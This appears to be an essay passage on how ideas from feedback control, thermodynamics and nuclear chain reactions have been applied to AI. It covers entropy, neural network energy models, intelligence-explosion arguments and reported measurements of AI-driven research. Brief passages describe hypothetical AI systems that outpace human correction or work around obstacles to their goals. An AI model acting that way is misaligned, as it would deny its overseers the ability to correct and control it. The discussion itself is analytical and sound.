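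The stories are metaphors, but the argument behind them comes from feedback and doesn't depend on them. A controller reduces the gap between a measured quantity and a set goal. It cannot check whether that goal is what its users want, so a better controller will reach a bad goal more reliably. People who watch the machine and correct it form a second feedback loop around the first, and Wiener worried that this outer loop would be too slow. Machines act much faster than people, he pointed out, so the harm may be done by the time an operator understands what has gone wrong. A gun has the same fault when its motor corrects an error that is already out of date.

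Samuel replied in *Science* that September, under the same title with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, barring a rare malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether machines can have purposes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined purpose so that a torpedo has one, while Samuel, like Taylor, would not apply the word to a machine. But Wiener's warning doesn't depend on that definition. It depends only on the premises that people may put in a goal that differs from what they want, and that they may be unable to correct it in time. Samuel conceded in his reply that whatever the programmer puts in will come out, which makes the first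 premise more serious. His reply would answer Wiener if programmers always wrote down exactly what they wanted. That is easy in checkers, because the rules state who has won, but nobody has such a rule for war.

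## Entropy and energy move from physics into information, life and machine design, from 1944

Feedback requires a message about the error, so engineers who studied control also wanted to measure messages. In 1948, Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* each proposed a way to do this. Both measures have the form of entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had already used entropy in *What is Life?* in 1944 to describe how organisms stay alive. From the 1980s, researchers borrowed the physics of energy and temperature to design neural networks. Many of these comparisons are formal analogies, which depend on shared mathematics.

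### Heat and the second law

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word entropy in 1865, in research that began with the efficiency of steam engines. When a small amount of heat *Q* slowly enters a body at absolute temperature *T*, the body's entropy rises by *Q*/*T*. Schrödinger insisted that entropy is as definite as the length of a rod, and gave melting as an example. A gram of ice takes about 334 joules to melt at 273 kelvin (0 °C), so its entropy rises by 334/273, or about 1.2 joules per kelvin.

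Suppose 100 joules flow from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin. The hot body loses 100/400 = 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cool one gains 100/300, about 0.33, so the total rises by about 0.08. If the heat flowed the other way, the total would fall, and nobody ever sees this happen by itself. In its basic form, the second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not decrease. The hot body can lose entropy because it is not isolated. A refrigerator likewise lowers the entropy of the food inside it, but warms the kitchen and raises the entropy there by more.

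The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the law by counting arrangements of molecules. A glass of water looks the same under an enormous number of them. If *W* is the number of arrangements that fit what an observer can measure, the entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Wiener used the example of particles in a bottle divided into two halves. With 100 particles, only one arrangement puts them all on the left, while about 10²⁹ put 50 on each side. If the particles start on the left and move at random, they will almost certainly spread out, and the entropy will rise.

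The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs extended Boltzmann's formula to arrangements that are not equally likely. His formula is *S* = −*k* Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of arrangement *i*. When all *W* arrangements have probability 1/*W*, it reduces to Boltzmann's.

### Shannon's bits

Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how fast a telegraph or telephone line could carry messages. He set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because a line must work for any message the sender might choose. He measured the uncertainty about which message will come, in bits, as *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

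For a fair coin, each side has a probability of 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so each side contributes 0.5 bits and *H* is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, *H* is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. *H* is lower because the receiver gets 3.3 bits from tails, which is rare, but only 0.15 bits from heads, the usual result.

This number determines how far a source's messages can be compressed. Shannon proved that when *N* is large, a source that produces *N* symbols behaves for most purposes as though it had only 2 to the power *HN* possible messages. A thousand tosses of the biased coin have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, but about 2⁴⁶⁹ of them account for nearly all the probability. A good code can therefore record the tosses in roughly 469 binary digits instead of 1,000.

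Shannon noticed that *H* had the form of entropy in statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles, and he adopted the name. But his theorems about codes do not depend on the analogy. He showed that only this formula, up to a constant, meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. He then added that his theory did not need even this proof, because the "real justification" of the definitions lay in their implications.

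In a well-known story published by the engineer Myron Tribus in 1964, von Neumann recommended the name "entropy" to Shannon because nobody really knew what entropy was, so anyone who used the word would have the advantage in a debate. Shannon denied this in an interview with Price (1984), and he had already used the word in a 1945 report on cryptography. Still, the name encouraged people to expect more from the theory. In an introduction to Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver wrote that anyone who meets entropy in communication theory has "a right to be rather excited".

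### One formula, two quantities

Gibbs's and Shannon's entropy formulas differ only in the constant *k* and the base of the logarithm, so one bit corresponds to *k* ln 2, about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In Hesse's columns, the two entropies have a few likenesses and more differences.

| | Entropy in physics | Entropy in communication |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −*k* Σ *p* ln *p* | −Σ *p* log₂ *p* |
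| What the probabilities describe | Microscopic states of a physical system | Messages that a source might send |
| How people measure it | From heat and temperature | From the frequencies of symbols |
| Link with heat | *Q*/*T* | None in general |
| Direction of change | Does not fall in an isolated system | Does not rise when a fixed rule rewrites the message |

The last row comes from Shannon's theorem about machines with finite memory that turn one string of symbols into another by fixed rules. For instance, a program that replaces every letter of a text with an A reduces *H* to zero. The match between the formulas alone therefore doesn't justify applying the second law of thermodynamics to messages.

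The two quantities also differ greatly in size. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, so a thorough shuffle of a new pack adds about 226 bits. Multiplied by *k* ln 2, that is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin, while melting a gram of ice adds 1.2. Schrödinger compared the second law with the way books in a library and papers on a desk fall into disorder, but pointed out that this happens because people don't put things back. The physics of heat doesn't apply to the books, since the motion of molecules doesn't move them, but the counting argument does, because there are many more untidy arrangements than tidy ones and careless people choose among them more or less at random.

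*A few exciting words* (Bawden and Robinson, 2014) reviews the long dispute over information and entropy. It quotes the physicist Donald MacKay, who held that the entropies of information theory and thermodynamics are equivalent only when the set of possibilities consists of the states of a physical system in thermodynamic equilibrium, meaning that its temperature is even and nothing further changes. The chemist Kenneth Denbigh argued that both subjects rest on probability theory and so would need functions of the same form, whether or not those functions stood for the same thing.

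In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a better explanation of why the formula recurs. Suppose that someone knows only the average energy of a system and wants to assign probabilities to its states without further assumptions. Jaynes chose the probabilities that make *H* as large as the known average allows, and recovered the standard results of statistical mechanics. Ecologists now use the same method on data unrelated to heat. On this account, the formula is a tool for reasoning from incomplete knowledge, and physicists who study 10²³ molecules always have incomplete knowledge. This is the kind of fact that Norton requires to support an analogy. It justifies using the same calculations in physics and information theory, but it doesn't mean that uncertainty about a text is a form of heat.

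### What organisms feed on

Nonliving things soon come to rest when left alone in uniform surroundings. Schrödinger asked how organisms avoid this for so long. Everything an organism does produces entropy, so it can stay alive only by getting rid of entropy as fast as it produces it. He described this as feeding on "negative entropy". In Boltzmann's formula, entropy is *k* log *D*, where *D* measures disorder. Negative entropy is therefore *k* log(1/*D*), which Schrödinger read as a measure of order. Animals get this order from food, and plants get most of theirs from sunlight.

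Other physicists objected, and Schrödinger added a note in response. He wrote that for an audience of physicists he would have discussed free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Franz Simon had pointed out that the argument could not explain why people eat complicated organic compounds rather than charcoal or diamond, which are also highly ordered. Schrödinger agreed that the energy in food matters, and he took back a joke about restaurants that print calories on the menu.

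With that correction, Schrödinger's account is sound. It is a literal claim rather than an analogy, because organisms obey the second law just as steam engines do. But it explains little about life in particular, since a candle flame also keeps going by taking in fuel and oxygen and giving off heat and waste gases. The argument describes only a condition that living things have to meet. Some later theories, such as dissipative adaptation, are attempts to explain more of biology with thermodynamics.

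### Wiener's minus sign

Wiener gave information the opposite sign from the one Shannon gave it. In *Cybernetics*, he called the amount of information in a system a measure of its organisation and entropy a measure of its disorganisation, so that "the one is simply the negative of the other". Bawden and Robinson quote him as writing in 1950 that information and entropy differ only in sign and perhaps in a numerical factor.

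Shannon and Wiener measured the same quantity but gave it opposite signs. If a prize lies in one of eight boxes and a message names the box, the receiver's uncertainty falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to zero. Shannon assigned 3 bits to the message because it could have named any of the eight boxes, while Wiener measured the 3-bit fall in the receiver's uncertainty. Shannon called the difference a "mathematical pun". One critic showed in 1968 that the proofs of Léon Brillouin, a physicist who followed Wiener's convention, still work with all the signs reversed.

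The sign does cause confusion when people describe the quantity in words. Random letters have a higher *H* than English, because the structure of the language determines about half of what people write, by Shannon's estimate. A reader who calls Shannon's quantity "order", as Wiener's convention suggests, would have to conclude that a page of gibberish is more orderly than a page of prose.

Wiener used his convention to compare organisms with machines. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that machines may resemble people in being "pockets of decreasing entropy" in a world where entropy as a whole tends to increase. Both take in information through sense organs, make decisions that depend on earlier decisions, and produce some local organisation by acting on those decisions.

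Wiener himself limited this comparison to the claim that organisms and machines could both work locally against the general trend, and did not mean that their physical or chemical processes were the same. He also warned that defining life as whatever swims against the current of entropy would mean including many astronomical phenomena with only "the shadiest resemblance" to it. These cases answer the fourth of the five questions, whether an equally good source would give the opposite conclusion. A freezer maintains local order, as an organism does, but makes no effort to survive. Maintaining local order does not cause a system to try to survive, so the fact that organisms do both is no reason to infer that machines that maintain local order will try to survive too.

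### "The Bandwagon"

In the 1950s, researchers in many fields took up information theory. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, quotes a paper that proposed to examine birdsong as communication in the presence of noise. The chapter adds that the words "information theory" were often a shortcut to research funding. In 1953, a draft article for *Fortune* compared the theory with relativity and quantum theory, and Shannon asked for something "much more modest". In 1955, the chairman of a professional group on information theory asked its members whether they should move into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

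Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He described its core as a branch of mathematics and said its basic results had a specific aim that was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, and thought some results were already promising. But he said that establishing an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take hypotheses and slow experimental work.

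This is close to Bartha's view that an analogy can make a hypothesis worth testing without making it probable. The fashion continued despite Shannon's warning. In 1961 the physicist Peter Landsberg suggested that Shannon's entropy might apply to music, linguistics and economics, and sketched a thermodynamic version of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism with entropy in place of happiness.

### The cost of erasing a bit

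Information and heat are literally, physically linked in one case, which physicists discovered through a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell set in the nineteenth century. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, who watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side grows hot and the other cold, so the entropy of the gas falls, apparently without any work.

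Wiener answered that the demon needs light to see the molecules. If the light is in equilibrium with the gas, it comes equally from every direction and the demon cannot see them. If it is not, collisions between light and molecules bring them towards equilibrium and eventually stop the demon from working. The physicist Leo Szilard had calculated in 1929 that the second law holds if each choice the demon makes between two options adds *k* ln 2 to the entropy of the whole system.

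In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM traced an unavoidable cost to the erasure of information. His argument needs only the second law.

1. A memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has two possible states and an entropy of *k* ln 2.
2. The computer resets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. The cell now has one possible state and an entropy of zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
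4. Heat equals temperature times entropy, so the surroundings receive at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, a warm room, Landauer's bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound with a microscopic bead in a laser trap with two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards Landauer's value. The physicist Charles Bennett had earlier used the bound to settle Maxwell's puzzle, since the demon must eventually erase its record of the molecules.

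The bound applies to every AI chip that erases bits, but present chips use far more energy than it requires. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers therefore have room to make chips far more efficient before they reach the bound, although other obstacles may stop them earlier.

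Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase information does not limit the amount of computation. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, and so avoid erasing its intermediate results. The bound is also the same for a chip that runs a language model as for one that runs a payroll, so nobody can use it to predict how capable an AI system will become or what aims it will have.

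### Networks with an energy

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the mathematics of magnets to design a neural network that works as a memory. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and each pair of atoms has lower energy when they point the same way or, in some materials, opposite ways. Hopfield replaced the atoms with units that take the value +1 or −1, and the forces between atoms with weights. The network's energy is *E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, summed over all pairs of units, where *s*ᵢ is the value of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*.

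A network of three units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1). The designer sets each weight to the product of the two units' values in the pattern, so *w*₁₂ = 1, *w*₁₃ = −1 and *w*₂₃ = −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), its energy is 1. Each unit in turn multiplies the other units' values by the connecting weights, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. For the second unit, the total is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it switches to +1. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3, and no further switch occurs.

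The energy *E* never rises, because a unit switches only when its total has the opposite sign, and such a switch always lowers *E*. The network has a limited number of states, so it must eventually stop. The proof requires each weight to be the same in both directions. If unit 1 instead copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the two switch for ever and have no energy to minimise. Connections between real nerve cells are generally not symmetric, so the result for Hopfield's network does not automatically hold for brains.

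Hopfield's analogy also led to a numerical prediction. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky applied the theory of disordered magnets to the network and calculated that it could store about 0.14 random patterns per unit before its memory broke down in a phase transition. Simulations agreed fairly well. The analogy could yield a prediction because Hopfield had designed the network to follow the magnets' equations, although Hesse thought formal analogies useless for prediction.

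### Temperature

A Hopfield network only moves to states of lower energy, so it can get stuck in one that matches none of the stored patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, working with David Ackley, addressed this problem in the early 1980s with the Boltzmann machine. Its units switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the energy, so the network sometimes moves to a state of higher energy and escapes. If it runs for long enough, each state turns up with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is the state's energy and *T* is the temperature. Boltzmann found the same rule for molecules in equilibrium, and Jaynes's method gives it when only the average energy is known.

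For a system with just two states, of energy 0 and 1, the second has the probability e^(−1/*T*) / (1 + e^(−1/*T*)).

| Temperature *T* | Probability of energy 0 | Probability of energy 1 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.998 |

At a low temperature, the system is almost always in its lower-energy state, while at a high temperature it spends about half its time in each of the two states.

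To train a Boltzmann machine, developers compare two runs. In the first they fix some of the units to match the training examples, and in the second they let the whole network run freely. If two units are on together more often in the first run than in the second, developers raise the weight between them. If they are on together less often, developers lower it. These changes make the network more likely to produce the training examples when it runs freely.

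Today's language models have a temperature setting, unrelated to the physical temperature of the chip, that uses the same formula. A language model produces a score *z* for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The program chooses each token with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), which is Boltzmann's rule with −*z* as the energy. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the table gives their probabilities exactly. Users choose a low temperature for predictable text and a high one for variety.

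The physics applies to each token but not, in general, to a whole passage. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model begins with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. The most probable passage is then the one that begins with B, at 40 per cent, while each passage that begins with A has a probability of 6 per cent. A physical system with these passages as its states would settle into the B passage as it cooled. A language model at a low temperature would nearly always begin with A, because the program applies the rule one token at a time.

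### Diffusion models

In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Bawden and Robinson describe a drop of blue ink in a tank of water, which spreads until the whole tank is pale blue and will not form a drop again within many times the age of the universe. A diffusion model starts from a similar process, in which a program repeatedly shrinks the value of every pixel in a picture a little and adds a little random noise. If each step multiplies the old value by √0.99, less than 1 per cent of the original remains after 1,000 steps, and the picture has become almost pure noise.

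Developers then train a neural network to estimate the noise added to a picture. To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. The method relies on a mathematical result that when diffusion steps are small enough, the reverse of each step has the same simple form, so the network only has to estimate where to centre it. Many image generators released from 2021 onward work this way.

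The ink's apparent regathering doesn't violate the second law, because the pixels are numbers in a computer that draws electricity and gives off heat, so they are not an isolated system. The program also makes a new picture, using what the network learned from a very large number of training pictures, rather than recovering a particular lost one.

Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on the foundations of machine learning with neural networks. The prize recognised the influence of physics on the field, but most of today's language models descend only indirectly from the Boltzmann machine. Developers train them by gradient descent on errors in predicting text, without waiting for the network to reach equilibrium.

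### Equations and vocabulary

The physicist Ingo Müller, whom Bawden and Robinson quote, demanded that anyone who takes entropy into a new field also take temperature, heat and work. A Boltzmann machine meets much of this demand. In the two-state example, the rise in entropy (in natural logarithms) equals a small rise in average energy divided by *T*, as in Clausius's rule. Someone who knows the physics can therefore calculate what the machine will do.

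Programmers also speak of "software entropy" when a program becomes harder to understand with each hurried repair. This usage has no counterparts to temperature and heat, and no equation connecting them. Studies of programs show that they often do decay in this way, but the second law of thermodynamics adds no further evidence.

The training of neural networks lies between these cases. Developers usually measure the error on a small random batch of examples at each step, so the weights follow a slightly random path, like a speck of dust in warm water. If the randomness were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere, the weights would in time follow Boltzmann's rule, with the error as their energy. In 2018 Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto found that in deep networks the randomness is far stronger in some directions than in others, and that the weights do not settle into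 an equilibrium like that of molecules. Physicists can still use energy and temperature as an approximate model of training, but they have to check each prediction against real networks.

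## Chain reactions, explosions and phase transitions as pictures of AI progress, from 1950

In 1950, Alan Turing compared minds with nuclear chain reactions, which can keep growing. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, predicted an "intelligence explosion." More recently, researchers have compared jumps in AI ability with phase transitions, and policy writers have looked to nuclear treaties for ways to govern AI. These comparisons rest on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

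### Turing's atomic pile

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered an objection he traced to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Samuel made much the same point against Wiener ten years later. Turing granted that a machine might respond to an idea and then fall quiet, like a piano string after a hammer hits it. But he also offered a second comparison, to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a small pile from outside, the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance may grow until it destroys the pile.

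Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

| | Source: an atomic pile | Target: a mind or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neutron | Idea |
| How one leads to the next | A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons | An idea suggests further ideas |
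| What stops the process | Neutrons escape from the pile, or other atoms absorb them | Turing named nothing |
| What takes it past the threshold | Greater size, so that fewer neutrons escape | Turing named nothing |

The last two rows should hold the causes, but Turing left their right-hand cells blank, so the comparison fails Hesse's causal condition as an argument. Turing described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than as an argument. The comparison does weaken Lovelace's objection a little, because an atomic pile obeys fixed laws and can still respond out of all proportion to what people put into it.

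### Good's explosion

Good applied the idea to machines that build machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

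Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and designs a machine with 1.5, which designs one with 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. Good needed a further premise about the size of the gains, and the word "explosion" makes it easy to overlook that he gave none.

### The multiplication factor

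In a nuclear chain reaction, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is 0.9, one neutron leads on average to 0.9 in the next generation, then 0.81, and so on. The total, including the first neutron, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the reaction stops. If *k* is 1.1, each generation is 10 per cent larger than the last, and after 50 generations there are about 117 neutrons for every one at the start.

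The speed of the reaction also depends on how long a generation lasts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of the first man-made pile to sustain a reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. At 0.06 per cent growth per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Generations lasted that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, as fission products decayed. If the other neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

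Fermi understood neutrons and uranium atoms well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would pass the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the design of intelligent systems nearly as well, and adds in a note that he is not arguing by analogy.

### A growth law for ability

As AI systems become more capable, they might make larger improvements, and might also make them faster. A common equation for both possibilities is d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ, where *A* is ability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, *c* is a constant, and *p* determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. In the table, ability starts at 1 and at first rises by 0.1 a year.

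| Power *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Ability after 9 years | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 2.1 | Keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 | Doubles at a steady pace |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 10 | Becomes infinite at year 10 |

When *p* is 2, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. No real ability can become infinite, so the law would have to fail at some point, and the important question is how far ability would rise before then.

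The equation also shows that AI could grow in ways a uranium pile cannot. A pile with a constant *k* above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to a *p* of 1. Raising *k* from 1.0006 to 2.3, roughly the value in a bomb, changes the constant *c* but not *p*. Such a pile therefore cannot match growth with *p* above 1, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It cannot match growth with *p* below 1 either, because ability would keep rising, whereas a subcritical reaction dies out. Anyone who puts AI "above critical" should therefore state whether progress would merely sustain itself or would also keep accelerating.

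Researchers can learn from the comparison with a nuclear pile to ask whether the return on each improvement is above a threshold. They have to get the answer from AI research, because the physics of uranium provides no evidence about the size of that return.

### The case for high returns

Yudkowsky sets out three possible answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", better performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an effort *w* returns only log *w*. Using base-10 logarithms, an effort of 1,000 returns 3. Adding that 3 to the effort raises the return to only 3.0013, and further rounds hardly change it. In an "intelligence combustion", AI becomes part of an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI system quickly improves itself by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for new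 chip factories.

He favours the third answer, mainly because people could reinvest the proceeds of farming, science and computing in more researchers and better tools, but never in larger or faster brains for themselves. An AI system might gain both size and speed, along with better basic algorithms. Yudkowsky expects more from faster minds than from a larger number of them, because a hundred people in one year cannot do what ten people do in ten years. He expects still more from better design, because no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual work. He also argues from human evolution, where he thinks large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection.

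The economist Robin Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the pace of growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. He warned that people find it far too easy to invent new abstractions for things they know little about. Yudkowsky replied that a trend set by human researchers need not continue when the researchers change. He also complained that each forecaster picks a different set of past cases and gets a different answer, a fault that the fourth of the five questions is meant to catch. Both men's criticisms are fair. Yudkowsky identified a kind of investment with no precedent, but he had no measurement of its return and conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

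He saw another limit to the nuclear comparison. An AI system with goals might try to get around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out. He therefore thought economics was a better guide than physics.

### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, has intelligence double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt.

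1. *Good ideas become harder to find.* The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation.
2. *One slow step can hold up the whole process.* If a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on a step they can't, it can never run more than ten times faster.
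3. *Physical resources run short.* Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
4. *Computing power may not buy intelligence in proportion.* In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also warns against projecting a curve too far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population growth. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

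These are good reasons to reject any argument that infers an explosion from a few years of fast growth, but they don't establish that *p* is below 1. According to Thorstad, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies put more money and people into the research. If AI systems could do the research, the supply of researchers might grow much faster than it ever has. The dispute is therefore about whether research effort would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

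Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend the hypothesis against such criticisms in *Rebooting the singularity*, partly with a mathematical model of this contest. A simplified model of the same kind works as follows.

1. Let *R* be all the research effort so far. Each time *R* doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times, so efficiency is proportional to *R*ʳ.
2. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them.
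3. Research effort therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to *R*ʳ. This is the growth law again, with *r* as the power.

Progress accelerates without new chips if *r* is above 1, but the evidence is thin. For linear programming, a long-established method of optimisation, one estimate of *r* has a 90 per cent interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values both below and above 1.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected to the second step, arguing that identical copies of a system are worth less than different people. Suppose that doubling the number of copies multiplies useful effort by only 2 to the power γ. The growth law then has the power γ*r*. If *r* is 1.5 and γ is 0.6, this power is 0.9, and the doublings slow down. The paper's defender imagined a company that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava, and argued that the copies could retrain and have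 new ideas, while a company that hired more people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The critic answered that a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots, but neither of them had a measurement of γ.

### What AI companies have measured

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

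In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was counted as leading a task if it did most of it from high-level instructions while people supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

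OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, counted 3.1 working days of effort by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for every human working day in the company's research organisation. OpenAI's second report under the same title, published in November, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results were uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75 per cent of the time at complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

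These figures show that AI now does a substantial and fast-growing part of AI research, but they don't measure *k*, which depends on how much one improvement in AI speeds up the next. Suppose that Anthropic's tasks are done one after another and that 26 per cent of the work takes 26 per cent of the time. If Claude did its share instantly and nothing else changed, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The growth in OpenAI's figure doesn't give *k* either, because a percentage that has doubled from 23 to 46 can double only once more before it reaches the limit of 100.

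OpenAI expressed similar reservations in September. It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks agents do worst would become the bottlenecks. Its researchers were running more experiments, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. Humans had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

People who study the question disagree about how much faster work speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that progress would double only if productivity rose roughly fortyfold, about ten times the gain the company had observed. The post's own guess is that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. An outside assessment has not resolved the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment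 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Measures of the finished systems have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, at about the same time as models trained to reason at length and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A high *k* would produce an acceleration, but so would new methods and more spending by people. To separate these causes, a company could give similar research teams the same computing power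 but AI models of different strengths, and compare how much each team improved the next model.

### Sudden abilities

Water stays liquid as it cools from 10 °C to 1 °C, then freezes at 0 °C. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change at a critical value of some quantity, here temperature. Unlike a chain reaction, which describes growth over time, a phase transition describes how behaviour depends on that quantity. An AI ability could therefore appear abruptly as developers build larger models, even if no model ever improved another.

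Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they compared the appearance of such abilities to phase transitions. In one of their examples, versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at about that size. Extrapolating from the smaller versions' scores would not have predicted the rise.

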